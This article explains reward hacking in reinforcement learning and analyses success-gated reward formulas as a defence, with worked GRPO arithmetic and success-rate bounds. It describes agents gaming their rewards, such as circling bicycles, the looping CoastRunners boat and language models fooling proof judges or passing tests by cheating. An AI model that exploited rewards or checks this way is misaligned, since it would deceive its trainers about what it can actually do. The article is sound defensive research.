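# Giving reward only when the task succeeds: a defence against reward hacking and what it costs

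## Rewards for progress and how agents exploit them

Reinforcement learning methods train a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, a scoring rule turns the outcome into a number (the reward), and a learning algorithm adjusts the program to collect more reward. Researchers have used these methods to train programs that play backgammon, balance a simulated bicycle and, more recently, write code and solve mathematics problems. The trainer does not need to know how to do the task but must decide what to reward.

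A designer can reward an agent once, when it succeeds at the task, or can also reward steps that seem to lead towards success. Rewarding these steps can speed up learning a great deal, but it can also let the agent collect a lot of reward without ever doing the task. Rewarding only success is a defence against this, but it has drawbacks.

### A bicycle on a row of squares

A small example illustrates most of the vocabulary. It comes from Klassen's (2016) lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, on a 1999 paper of the same name by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell. A bicycle starts at the left end of a row of five squares, and the goal is the square at the right end. The *agent* is the program that steers. The *state* is the situation in which it has to choose, here the square the bicycle is on, and an *action* is a move left or right. The agent loses one point for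 an ordinary move and gains 100 for the move onto the goal square. An *attempt*, or episode, runs from the start until the bicycle reaches the goal or time runs out. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each state, and often gives each action a probability instead of fixing one choice.

Adding up the rewards of an attempt gives its *return*. The straight ride takes four moves and returns −1 − 1 − 1 + 100 = 97. Many set-ups also use a *discount factor*, a number γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

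return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

With γ = 0.9, the straight ride has a return of only about 70, because the 100 points come on the fourth move and are discounted to 72.9. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return.

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same terms to language models. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and an attempt is one complete response. Trainers nearly always set γ to 1 and typically give zero reward at every step except the last, so the return is the reward for the complete response.

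### Why trainers pay for progress

An untrained agent behaves roughly at random. Random moves soon reach the goal on five squares, but they may never reach it on a harder task. If success takes ten right choices in a row, and the agent makes each one correctly half the time, one attempt in 1,024 succeeds, and every further choice halves the odds. Until an attempt succeeds, a reward for success alone gives every attempt the same score, so the learning algorithm can't tell which attempts were better.

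Parr (2024) points out in *Shaping* that a trainer who rewards a dog only for a complicated feat may never get to give a reward. An owner who wants a dog to fetch slippers therefore rewards it first for walking into the closet, then for going near the slippers, then for picking them up, and only later for the whole errand. Psychologists call this shaping. Reinforcement learning researchers borrowed both the word and the practice, and a reward for an intermediate step is a *progress reward*.

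Progress rewards also help when feedback is delayed. Randløv (1998), a popular article titled *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), illustrates the difficulty with an agent that turns the handlebars back and forth a few times and then receives a penalty because the bicycle has fallen over. The agent has to work out which of those moves caused the fall. A reward that closely follows a good move makes this easier.

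An agent can still learn from a *terminal reward*, one that comes only at the end of an attempt. Randløv's agent learned to balance from only the penalty for falling. In one run, the longest of the first 151 rides covered seven metres; on average, the agent needed about 500 falls before it could stay upright for 1,000 seconds. Balancing probably suits a terminal reward because even failed rides get different scores. With γ below 1, a later fall carries a smaller discounted penalty, so a slightly longer ride scores slightly better. Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program, which Randløv also describes, had a different advantage. It played against itself, so every game had a winner, but it still needed more than a million games.

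If an agent riding to a distant goal is rewarded only for arriving, it gets no reward whether it misses by a metre or a kilometre. The obvious remedy is to reward it for getting closer.

### Three loops

On the row of squares, suppose the trainer adds 3 points for every move to the right. Each move right then earns a net 2 points, and each move left still loses 1. One move in each direction gains 1 point and returns the bicycle to where it started. Without discounting, repeating this loop forever earns more than any fixed reward at the goal, and Klassen concludes that going in a circle is now better than going to the goal.

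Discounting can keep the agent out of the loop, but only by luck. At γ = 0.99, the straight ride is worth about 103 points and endless shuttling between the first two squares about 51, so the agent prefers the goal. At γ = 0.999, the figures are about 106 and 501. Trainers normally raise the discount factor to make an agent take account of distant consequences, but here doing so can make the agent prefer the loop.

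*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes a similar exploit by an agent learning to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In a passage that Klassen quotes, Randløv and Alstrøm recall that their first experiments rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because it gained reward on the half of each lap that headed towards the goal and lost none on the other half.

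Ng, Harada and Russell retold the bicycle story in their 1999 paper and added one about a soccer robot. Since possession matters in soccer, the robot's designers rewarded it for touching the ball. It learned to stay beside the ball and vibrate, touching it as often as possible. The paper's main result is a theorem that rules out such loops for one form of progress reward, in which moving away from the goal subtracts as much reward as moving toward it added.

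The best-known case is an agent that OpenAI researchers trained in 2016 to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people would take the aim to be finishing the race quickly and ahead of the other boats. However, players score by hitting targets along the route and get no points directly for completing the course. The researchers assumed that the score would track the aim. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each pass to catch them as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track, but its score averaged 20 percent above that of human players.

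Later accounts tend to group the boat with the other two examples. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), for instance, describe the targets as a shaping reward in *Specification gaming*. But according to OpenAI, the researchers used the game's existing scoring system as the reward and did not add the targets to help the agent learn. The difference affects how the reward can be fixed. The bicycle's trainers could remove a badly designed bonus and still reward the agent for arriving, but removing the targets would have left the boat with almost no reward. Someone would have had to write a test for finishing the race.

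All three agents engaged in *reward hacking*, which means raising the measured reward in ways that do not serve the task it stands for. Krakovna and colleagues use "specification gaming" for behaviour that meets the literal objective but not its purpose. Such behaviour does not always involve a loop. In another of their examples, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. An agent can do this without understanding that it is cheating, because the learning algorithm strengthens whatever behaviour collected reward. Better algorithms can make the problem worse, because they may find intricate shortcuts that a weaker one would never come across.

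### How a reward turns into learning

Exactly how a payment strengthens behaviour depends on the algorithm. The two that dominate the training of language models, PPO and GRPO, are both *policy-gradient* methods. The agent makes some attempts, and the algorithm then changes its internal parameters a little, so that actions from attempts that went well become more probable and actions from attempts that went badly become less so. For a single action, the basic push on the parameters is

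A × ∇ log π(action | state)

Here π(action | state) is the probability of that action under the current policy, and ∇ log π is the direction to move the parameters to raise that probability. The size of A scales the update, and its sign determines whether the action becomes more or less likely.

The simplest choice for A is the return itself, which is correct on average but, as Yang and colleagues note, very noisy. If every attempt earns between 90 and 100 points, the algorithm makes all of them more likely and learns only from the small differences between the increases. Subtracting a baseline, an estimate of what the agent would normally have earned from that point, leaves the *advantage*, which is how much better or worse things went than usual. PPO (proximal policy optimization) trains a second model to supply the baseline.

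GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024, does without the second model. It has the agent attempt the same task several times and uses the group's average reward as the baseline. The *group-relative advantage* of attempt i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

In the basic version, when an attempt gets a single reward at the end, every token in it gets the same Aᵢ, whether it belongs to a pointless step or the decisive one.

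Suppose only the first of four attempts at a programming task succeeds, with a reward of 1 for working code and 0 otherwise. The mean reward is 0.25. The squared distances from the mean are 0.5625 for the success and 0.0625 for each failure. They average 0.1875, so the standard deviation is √0.1875 = 0.433. Dividing each attempt's distance from the mean by the standard deviation gives 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73 for the success and −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58 for each failure. Some implementations divide by three rather than four when they average the squares, which gives +1.5 and −0.5. The table compares this group with three others.

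| What happens in the group | Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt succeeds | 1, 0, 0, 0 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| All four fail | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| All four fail, but the first collects a progress reward of 0.1 | 0.1, 0, 0, 0 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| The first succeeds; the second fails but collects 1.5 in progress rewards | 1, 1.5, 0, 0 | +0.58, +1.35, −0.96, −0.96 |

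When all four attempts fail and only success is rewarded, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal. Trainers want progress rewards because they break this tie. But dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the rewards, so a bonus of 0.1 for one failure among four is reinforced as strongly as the success in the first row. Without the division, its advantage would be 0.075, against 0.75 for the success. Keeping progress rewards small therefore gives no protection in a group where every attempt fails. The last row resembles the boat's situation, because the algorithm reinforces a failure more than twice as strongly as the one attempt that worked.

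### Paying only for success

The circling bicycle, the vibrating robot and the burning boat all earned rewards that they kept regardless of how the attempt ended. Yang and colleagues make the general point that each added shaping term gives the policy something new to exploit, and that rewards given only at the end are harder to hack because they offer fewer degrees of freedom.

Some researchers have made the same choice for practical reasons. *Autonomous robotic nanofabrication with reinforcement learning* (2020) describes an agent that learned to lift a single molecule off a surface with the tip of a microscope. The researchers could not observe the positions of the atoms well enough to judge the intermediate steps, so they gave a reward of +1 for lifting the molecule clear and −1 for breaking its bond with the tip. They also gave a small progress reward of 0.01 for each step that did not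 end the attempt. This was fairly safe because every step pulled the molecule a further 0.1 ångström (a hundredth of a nanometre) from the surface, so the agent could not collect the reward by moving in circles.

Most tasks let an agent go in circles and collect the same progress rewards repeatedly. For these tasks, the proposal is to reward only success. In the simplest version, called a *finish-only reward*, the agent receives one fixed reward if it passes a *success check* at the end of the attempt, such as a set of unit tests or an answer key, and nothing otherwise. A looser version keeps the rewards for progress or good conduct but counts them only in attempts that pass the check.

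## The forms a success-gated reward can take

A trainer who rewards only success must still decide what counts as success, how an attempt ends and whether anything else can earn reward alongside it. For example, an agent that books medical appointments through a web form could also be rewarded for each field it fills in. Verma (2026) warns in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* that an agent rewarded this way learns to fill in fields over and over without completing the task.

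Suppose the form has four fields, the limit is 30 actions, and the agent makes four attempts. In the first, it types the right values and then retypes them until it runs out of actions. In the second, it fills in the fields correctly, reaches the page where users review their entries, and stops. In the third, it submits the form with two wrong values. Only the fourth attempt, in which it submits four correct values, gets the patient the right appointment.

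### What the check tests and how an attempt ends

When an agent fills in a clinic's form, the best thing for the success check to inspect is the record in the clinic's database, which the agent can't change just by claiming to be done. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) uses this kind of check for web agents. It builds synthetic websites and computes rewards from their backend records, which the agent never sees.

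Tasks that have neither unit tests nor an answer key need a judge. *H²R* (Tu, Li and Wen, 2026) trains models on mathematics problems that usually require a proof. A second language model judges whether each proof is complete and valid, using a human-written solution as a reference. A gate that relies on a judge can be no more reliable than that judge.

Trainers usually check for success once, after the attempt has ended. On the synthetic websites, the check instead runs after every action, so the agent does not have to signal that it has finished. With this setup, the trainer should end the attempt at the first success or give the reward only once. Otherwise the agent could stay in the finished state and collect the reward again at every step.

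When the check runs only at the end of an attempt, there must be a rule for when the attempt ends. In *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025), a programming agent ends its attempt by calling a tool named Submit, which turns its edits into a patch and closes the environment. If it hasn't called Submit after 15 turns, the attempt ends anyway. Submitting counts as *completion*, but *success* requires the patch to pass the tests, so an agent can get much better at completing attempts without succeeding any more often.

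Sun and colleagues give different rewards to different kinds of failure. The agent gets −2 if it never submits, −1 if it submits without having changed anything, 0 if its patch fails the tests and 10 if the patch passes. Group-relative advantages stay the same if the trainer adds a constant to every reward or multiplies them all by the same positive number, so what matters is the relative sizes of the gaps between rewards, including those between failures. If three attempts run out of turns without submitting and a fourth submits a failing patch, the rewards are −2, −2, −2 and 0, and the failing patch gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as a lone success would. The agent therefore learns to submit before it can solve anything. *MedScope* (2026), on a model that answers questions about clinical videos, gives 0 to both incorrect and overlong answers, so it has no such gap.

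A finish-only reward without discounting is the same whether the agent takes five actions or thirty. A discount factor below 1 gives faster successes more reward and leaves every failure at zero. A penalty for each action also encourages speed, but it applies to failed attempts too. At 0.01 per action, the penalty reduces the reward for a full 30-action attempt at the form by 0.30. If success earns 1 and always takes all 30 actions, an agent with less than about a 30 percent chance of succeeding gets more reward on average by giving up immediately.

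### Timing, grading and conditions

Rewards can differ in three separate ways: when the trainer gives them, how finely they are graded, and what they depend on. A program that passes 7 of 10 unit tests might receive a reward of 0.7. This reward is *graded* because it gives partial credit, whereas a *binary* reward takes only two values. Either kind is a terminal reward if the trainer gives it once, at the end.

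The terms "sparse" and "dense" blur the distinction between how finely a reward is graded and when it arrives. Tu and colleagues present their method as a middle ground between a sparse reward for the final answer and dense rewards for individual steps, but their formula gives each response a single number. A judge's rating of the reasoning makes that number more finely graded, but the reward comes no earlier.

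*Exploratory, Communicative, and Deployable* (2026) uses the opposite combination. A robot that moves objects gets 1.5 points as soon as it completes any one element of its goal. It gets no partial credit for an unfinished element, but it doesn't have to finish the other elements to get the reward.

A trainer who rewards only success has to wait until the attempt is over to know whether to give the reward. The trainer can still score individual steps along the way and reward them afterwards if the attempt succeeds. The delay needn't be a disadvantage, because the learning algorithm usually updates the agent only after the attempt has ended.

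### From a sum to a hard gate

Let S be 1 if the attempt passes the success check and 0 if it fails. Let A be the total of the *auxiliary rewards* (all rewards except the one for success), and let λ be the weight the trainer gives them. In the form example, suppose the auxiliary rewards are 0.1 each time the agent fills in a field and 0.2 when it reaches the review page. Then A is 3.0 for the attempt that fills in fields endlessly and 0.6 for each of the others.

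The finish-only reward ignores A:

R = S

The additive sum pays for everything separately:

R = S + λA

Sums of this kind are still in use. *ToolSearcher* (2026) rewards an agent that finds and uses tools by adding a score for its answer, one for the documents it retrieved and one for making about the right number of tool calls. With λ = 1, the sum gives 3.0 points for endless filling and 1.6 for the correct submission.

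A *hard gate* multiplies the auxiliary rewards by S, so that they count only in successful attempts:

R = S(1 + λA)

All three failed attempts at the form now earn 0, and the correct submission still earns 1.6. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) includes about the simplest version of this reward. A model that can zoom in on parts of an image gets an extra 0.1 when it both uses the zoom tool and answers correctly.

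Tu and colleagues use the same form with a graded bonus. If the answer is correct, the reward is 0.6 + 0.4 × min(1, p/4), where p is the judge's rating of the reasoning from 1 to 5, so a correct proof earns between 0.7 and 1. If the answer is wrong, the reward is 0, however well written the proof is. They gate the reward because the rating reflects how fluent an argument is more than whether it is valid. Since the problem already states the conclusion, a model could copy it, pad it with invalid steps and still get a good rating.

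Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, work out how these formulas affect learning under GRPO. They want models to write shorter responses. Under the additive sum, an attempt's advantage is proportional to

(S − mean S) + λ(A − mean A)

The auxiliary term has the same weight λ in every attempt, so it can influence learning even if no attempt in the group succeeds. Their alternative is to multiply the task reward by a factor L, which shrinks as the response gets longer. The advantage is then proportional to

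S(L − mean L) + mean L × (S − mean S) − covariance of S and L

The covariance is the same for every attempt in the group, and an attempt's own length enters only through the first term, which is zero if the attempt failed. With binary success, this is another way of writing the hard gate, because L can be written as 1 + λA, where A is negative. In the mathematics experiments, a correct response of average length keeps about 75 percent of its reward, and one twice as long keeps about 60 percent.

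If λA falls below −1, a success earns less than the zero given for a failure, and the agent learns to fail. The 1 in S(1 + λA) guarantees some reward for every success that incurs no penalties. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) omits the 1 and multiplies the result of the success check by the score of a discriminator, a model that rates how closely a solution resembles human work. A program that passes the tests but looks nothing like human work therefore earns almost nothing, whereas a bonus in S(1 + λA) can only add to the reward for a success. Using the product also means the trainer doesn't have to choose λ.

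A reward formula can leave some terms ungated. *StructReward* (2026) combines a small reward for correct formatting with a reward for the right answer and a larger one for matching reference steps. The reward for matching steps counts only if the answer is correct, so a wrong answer can earn only the formatting reward.

### Threshold gates

A gate need not wait for full success. Sun and colleagues rank their rewards, with the outcome at the top, and count the lower-ranked ones only if the outcome reaches a chosen threshold. In a simplified form, where O is the outcome reward and θ is the threshold,

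R = O + A if O ≥ θ, and R = O otherwise

Their auxiliary rewards are small rewards at each turn for correct formatting, working tool calls and choosing useful tools. With θ = −2, every attempt keeps them. At −1, the agent has to submit something, and at 0 it also has to have changed the code. The patch has to pass the tests only at 10. Their main experiments use θ = 0. Their printed formula closes the gate when O equals θ, but their description of the settings makes sense only if the gate opens there. On that reading, an attempt in the main experiments keeps its auxiliary rewards if the agent submits a patch that changes the code, even if the patch fails every test.

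In *RUBAS* (2026), a paper on safety training for agents, the gate depends only on whether an attempt finishes. The trainers score finished attempts against a list of criteria. They give a fixed −0.5 to attempts cut off by the length limit, which they consider too incomplete to score reliably.

Trainers can also nest one gate inside another. Sun and colleagues reward a working tool call only if it has the right format. *MATCH* (2026) checks a tool call's arguments only if the model has named the right tool. Without that gate, the model could earn partial credit for putting plausible arguments in a call to the wrong tool.

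A ranking can deliberately leave one reward ungated. *Drive by Hindsight and Foresight* (2026) describes a driving model that can call tools and consult a memory of earlier situations. The model earns a bonus for citing that memory only if its answer is correct, but it earns a little for a valid tool call even when the answer is wrong. The tool-call reward is ungated because, early in training, a fully gated reward would give no signal on questions the model can't yet answer. The drawback is that a wrong answer with a tool call earns more than a correct answer without one.

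### Soft gates and partial credit

A *soft gate* opens gradually as the result improves. Verma built one for an agent that answers questions by searching a collection of documents. It relies on the F1 score, which measures the overlap between the words of the answer and those of a reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1. The reward is

R = F1 + F1 × σ(F1) × A

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is the sigmoid function. A consists of a bonus for answers supported by the retrieved documents, minus penalties for excessive searching, repeated searches and malformed tool calls. The factor in front of A is 0 at F1 = 0, then 0.052 at 0.1, 0.311 at 0.5 and 0.731 at 1, so the gate never opens fully.

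The sigmoid adds little to the formula, because F1 lies between 0 and 1 and σ(F1) therefore stays between 0.5 and 0.731. The gate is close to a straight line, so multiplying A by a fixed fraction of F1 would have nearly the same effect.

Verma prefers this to a hard gate partly because he thinks a gate that jumps from 0 to 1 makes updates unstable, while a smooth one keeps the reward differentiable. But policy-gradient methods never differentiate the reward. In the update A × ∇ log π, the reward affects only the advantage A, and the derivative is that of the policy's log-probability. *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2015) points out that this kind of estimator works for discontinuous functions, and *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) makes the same point about discontinuous rewards. The expected reward still varies smoothly with the model's parameters,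 because it is an average weighted by probabilities that change smoothly. F1 isn't smooth anyway, since it jumps whenever the agent changes a word that matters.

A discontinuous reward can also rank attempts wrongly. Suppose a trainer deducts 0.2 for length from every response that scores above 0.5. A long response scoring 0.49 keeps its full score, while an equally long one scoring 0.51 drops to 0.31, so the worse response earns more. With a product like the one Li and colleagues use, the better of two equally long responses always earns more.

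The main advantage of a soft gate is partial credit, which Verma also mentions. Two nearly correct answers can get different rewards if only one of them has support in the documents, so the algorithm can learn before the agent gets an answer fully right. But wrong answers also earn some reward. If the reference is "Pierre Curie" and the agent answers "Marie Curie", one of the two words matches, so F1 is 0.5 and the agent receives 31 percent of its auxiliary rewards.

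A judge that grades meaning can avoid that mistake. In *LexiHorizon* (2026), a language model grades each answer on a five-level scale, from incorrect to fully correct. The search agent also gets a bonus that grows with the number of tool calls, up to 30. The trainers multiply this bonus by the answer reward, so heavy searching earns nothing if the answer is graded incorrect.

### What should stay outside the gate

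Verma's formula for the search agent applies the gate to the penalties as well as the bonus, so an agent whose answer shares no words with the reference earns 0 whether it searched once or fifty times. For web agents, he proposes three classes of reward instead.

| Class | When it counts | Examples for a web agent |
|---|---|---|
| Always on | In every attempt | Valid tool calls; penalties for forbidden actions and for repeating the same action |
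| Verified progress | When a check of the site's state confirms it | Correct values in the fields |
| Goal-gated extras | After success or, in a looser version, verified progress | Taking fewer steps; following a good path |

His formula is

R = terminal reward + format + safety − loops + g × (efficiency + path quality + optional extras)

where the gate g opens on success or verified progress. Here, verified progress only helps to open the gate. A trainer who also wants to pay for it, as the three classes suggest, has to add a term.

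Safety terms should apply whether or not the task succeeds, because an unsafe action does harm either way. Suppose the booking agent cancels another patient's appointment and then fails to submit the form. If the safety penalty is inside a hard gate, S = 0 removes it, and the attempt earns the same reward as a harmless failure. Since an agent fails most of its attempts early in training, most of its unsafe actions then would go unpenalized. The penalty also has to be larger than the reward for success. If success earns 1 and the cancellation subtracts only 0.5, the agent still gets more reward for booking the appointment by harming another patient than for failing safely.

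Deducting points for unsafe actions is better than adding them for safe ones, since an agent could collect a safety bonus by doing nothing. *AUDITPLAN* (2026) addresses a version of this problem in a language model that first writes a plan identifying the threat in a user's request, and then answers. A safe answer earns 2 points if the plan is correct but loses 0.5 if the plan is well formed but wrong, so refusing everything is no longer an easy way to score well. An unsafe answer after a correct plan loses 2. The reward also includes safety and format terms outside this gate.

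Loop penalties should also sit outside the success gate, because an agent that keeps retyping the same values usually fails, and a penalty applied only to successful attempts would rarely reach it. Efficiency bonuses belong inside the gate, because if failed attempts could earn them, an agent could collect the bonus by quitting at once.

Verified progress falls between these cases. This form rewards a change in the state of the world, not the action that was supposed to cause it. On the synthetic websites of *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, the agent earns reward when it satisfies more of the task's intermediate conditions and loses it when it undoes them. The robot in *Exploratory, Communicative, and Deployable* can't earn reward for the same element twice, because the trainers strike each completed element off its list. Retyping a correct value would earn nothing under either rule.

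### The four attempts compared

The table applies each formula to the four attempts at the form. For the graded rewards, the score is the share of submitted values that are correct, or 0 if the agent submitted nothing. The threshold row uses the outcome values of Sun and colleagues with θ = 0, and the soft gate is Verma's with this score in place of F1. In the last row, the agent gets 0.1 the first time each field holds the right value, loses 0.02 for each repeated action, and can get an efficiency bonus of 0.2 only if the task succeeds.

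| Form of reward | Fills fields until the limit | Stops at the review page | Submits two wrong values | Submits correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finish-only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Graded terminal reward | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Additive sum | 3.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Hard gate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Threshold gate | −2 | −2 | 0.6 | 10.6 |
| Soft gate | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 1.44 |
| Three classes | −0.12 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.6 |

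Only comparisons within a row matter, because GRPO rescales the rewards of each group. Under the additive sum, endless filling gets an advantage of +1.58 and the correct submission only +0.15. The soft gate reverses that order and gives the correct submission +1.53, but it also gives the half-wrong form +0.26, which makes submitting wrong values slightly more likely. With three classes, stopping at the review page with the right values gets a higher reward than submitting wrong ones. This seems reasonable for a medical appointment, though a trainer who mainly wanted the agent to submit something would prefer the threshold gate.

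The hard gate gives this group the same advantages as the finish-only reward, because rescaling cancels the bonus when only one attempt succeeds. The bonus can affect the advantages once a second attempt succeeds. If two correct submissions earn 1.6 and 1.2 and the other two attempts earn nothing, the successful attempts get advantages of +1.26 and +0.70.

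## Which incentives the gate removes and which it leaves

Under a hard gate, an attempt that fails the success check earns nothing, so an agent has no reason to go round in circles collecting progress rewards. A few lines of algebra show how much success the trainer can then count on. The gate still lets an agent give up some success for more auxiliary reward, or put off succeeding to collect more of it. (Success here means passing the check, even when the check is mistaken.)

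### The value of a loop

Suppose an agent gets 0.02 for every step that looks like work and 1 for finishing the task, which it can do at step 20. The discount factor is 0.99. If it keeps itself busy forever and never finishes, its return is

0.02 + 0.02 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.99² + … = 0.02 / (1 − 0.99) = 2.0

If the agent finishes at step 20, the 20 small credits are worth 0.02 × (1 − 0.99²⁰) / (1 − 0.99) = 0.36 and the point for finishing is worth 0.99¹⁹ = 0.83, for a total of 1.19. The loop is therefore worth more under the additive sum. Under a hard gate, the loop is worth 0 because the attempt never passes the check, so finishing is worth more for any discount factor and any size of credit.

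The trainer could instead make the reward for success larger than the value of the loop. When the agent is able to finish, continuing the loop forever is worth 2.0 from the next step, or 1.98 after one step of discounting, so finishing is the better choice if the success reward is above 1.98. But this assumes that the agent is sure to succeed. If its attempt to finish works one time in ten, and a failed try ends the attempt, the reward has to exceed 19.8. At the same odds with a discount factor of 0.999, it has to exceed about 200. The gate works without the trainer having to estimate these numbers.

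### How much success each reward guarantees

An agent usually has to choose among policies with different success rates, not just between finishing and looping. Let p be a policy's success rate and p* the highest rate any policy can reach. The auxiliary score A lies between 0 and 1 and has weight λ.

Take the policy that earns the most under the additive sum, S + λA. Its average reward is at most p + λ. The most successful policy earns at least p* on average, even if its auxiliary score is always 0. Since no policy earns more than the optimal one,

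p + λ ≥ p*, and therefore p ≥ p* − λ

Under the hard gate, S(1 + λA), a success earns between 1 and 1 + λ and a failure earns 0. The optimal policy's average reward is now at most p(1 + λ), while the most successful policy still earns at least p*. So

p(1 + λ) ≥ p*, and therefore p ≥ p* / (1 + λ)

For a hard task with p* = 0.05 and a modest weight of λ = 0.1, the additive bound is p ≥ −0.05, which every policy satisfies. Under the additive reward, a policy that always fails but has a perfect auxiliary score earns 0.1, while one that succeeds 5 percent of the time with no auxiliary score earns 0.05. The gated bound is p ≥ 0.0455, so the optimal policy under the gated reward keeps at least ten elevenths of the achievable success rate.

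| Highest achievable success rate | Weight λ | Guaranteed by the additive sum | Guaranteed by the hard gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | nothing | 0.045 |
| 0.9 | 1 | nothing | 0.45 |
| 0.05 | 1 | nothing | 0.025 |

When the weight λ is small, the gate makes little difference on an easy task. On a hard task, the additive sum requires a λ well below p*, which the trainer doesn't know before training. If p* is 0.05, guaranteeing half of the achievable success requires a λ of at most 0.025 under the sum, while the gate allows a λ of 1.

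Both bounds describe the worst case, and they apply only to the optimal policy. They don't promise that a learning algorithm will find it.

### Ranking attempts and ranking policies

At λ = 0.1, even the additive sum gives every success a higher reward than any failure, since a success earns at least 1 and a failure at most 0.1. But the agent maximizes its average reward, and a policy that never succeeds can still average more than one that occasionally does, because many small rewards for failing can outweigh a few large ones for succeeding.

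A reward scheme can rank every correct answer above every failure and still give a higher average reward to a policy that never solves the task. *RLPF* (2026), on training models to write fast programs, uses what it calls a staircase. Failed programs earn more the further they get, correct programs earn more the faster they run, and a floor keeps every correct program slightly above the best failure. If the best failure earns 0.5 and correct programs earn between 0.51 and 1, a policy whose programs always run but give the wrong output earns 0.5. A policy that solves 40 percent of the problems with the fastest possible programs, and earns nothing on the rest, averages 0.4.

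The same argument as before gives a bound for any scheme of this kind. If failures earn between 0 and f, and successes between m and M, with M above f, then the optimal policy has

p ≥ (m × p* − f) / (M − f)

With the staircase numbers above, the guarantee is 0.02 even if some policy could solve every problem. That policy might write slow programs and earn 0.51 each time. A policy could earn as much by solving only 2 percent of the problems with the fastest programs and writing programs that run but give the wrong output for the rest. The staircase gives a model something to learn from before it can write correct programs, but it weakens the guarantee.

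A hard gate sets f to 0, so the bound becomes p ≥ (m / M) × p*. The guarantee then depends on the ratio of the smallest reward for a success, m, to the largest, M.

The weights in *StructReward* make this ratio small. A right answer earns 0.25, and matching the reference steps adds up to 0.75 × 1.15 = 0.86, so successes earn between 0.25 and 1.11 before the format reward. If every response has the right format, the optimal policy is guaranteed only to keep at least 22 percent of the achievable success. For example, a model that is right 90 percent of the time by its own methods averages 0.225 before the format reward, less than the 0.278 averaged by one that is right only 25 percent of the time but follows the reference perfectly. If formatting varies as well, the ungated format reward of 0.10 gives f = 0.10, and nothing is guaranteed when p* is below 0.4.

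*Right in the Right Way* multiplies the result of the check by a rating of how human a solution looks, so the smallest reward for passing is close to 0 and the bound guarantees nothing. This is partly intentional, because some programs pass the tests by cheating and the rating is meant to take away their reward. A high minimum reward for passing is only desirable if the trainer trusts the check.

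### Earlier proofs in planning theory

The gated bound has a counterpart in research on planning how to reach a goal at low cost when success isn't certain. Freire and Delgado (2017), in *GUBS*, give each attempt a utility that falls as its cost rises, and add a constant K if it reaches the goal. They prove that a policy with a lower success rate can beat one with a higher rate only if the ratio of the lower rate to the higher exceeds K / (K + range), where the range is the difference between the highest and lowest utility of cost. Setting K = 1 and the range to λ gives a threshold of 1/(1 + λ). Their corollary is that when K equals the range, a policy that succeeds less than half the time can't beat one that always succeeds.

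The formula adds its two terms, as the additive sum does, but it behaves like a gate because failed attempts in this setting never end. They keep incurring costs and so get the lowest possible utility. If an agent could fail quickly and at low cost, it would still get some utility for keeping costs low, and the proof would no longer hold.

Crispino, Freire and Delgado, in *Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithm for SSPs Under the GUBS Criterion* (2024), call this type of guarantee α-strong priority for the goal. A criterion has it if it never prefers a policy whose success rate is less than α times that of the alternative. In their example, a traveller must be at the airport by 11 pm. Leaving now succeeds with probability 0.999, leaving in two hours with 0.998, and staying at home with 0. A criterion with α = 0.998 can choose either departure but never staying at home. For a gated reward, α is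 1/(1 + λ), so α = 0.998 requires a λ of about 0.002.

The strictest option, with α = 1, is a *lexicographic* rule, which compares success rates first and uses other scores only to break ties. Freire and Delgado object that it allows any loss on the other scores for any gain in success, however small. In their example, a person has to cross a river with a waterfall downstream, and can either walk any distance up to 9,999 metres and then swim, or walk 10,000 metres to a bridge. Under this rule the person always walks to the bridge, because only the bridge is perfectly safe. A trainer may well want to trade some success for better scores elsewhere, and λ sets the rate. Keeping at least 90 percent of the achievable success requires λ to be at most 1/9, or about 0.11.

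*From Absolute to Relative* (2026) applies a lexicographic rule to the responses within a group instead of to policies. The rule ranks correct responses above incorrect ones, then shorter ones above longer ones, and uses a reward model to order correct responses of similar length. Ranking a single group this way doesn't guarantee the highest success rate, because correct responses are still ranked against each other by length.

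### Trading success for auxiliary score

Under a gate, an agent can still prefer a less successful policy if its successes earn enough extra. Take λ = 1 and two policies. One succeeds 90 percent of the time and averages A = 0.2 when it does, and the other succeeds 60 percent of the time with A = 1:

0.9 × (1 + 0.2) = 1.08

0.6 × (1 + 1) = 1.20

The less successful policy earns more reward. For example, if the auxiliary score is for using few steps, the booking agent from the previous section might submit the form without checking its entries. It would make more mistakes, but each correct booking would earn more. Once λ drops below 0.71, the more successful policy earns more reward. At λ = 0.1, it earns 0.92 and the less successful policy earns 0.66.

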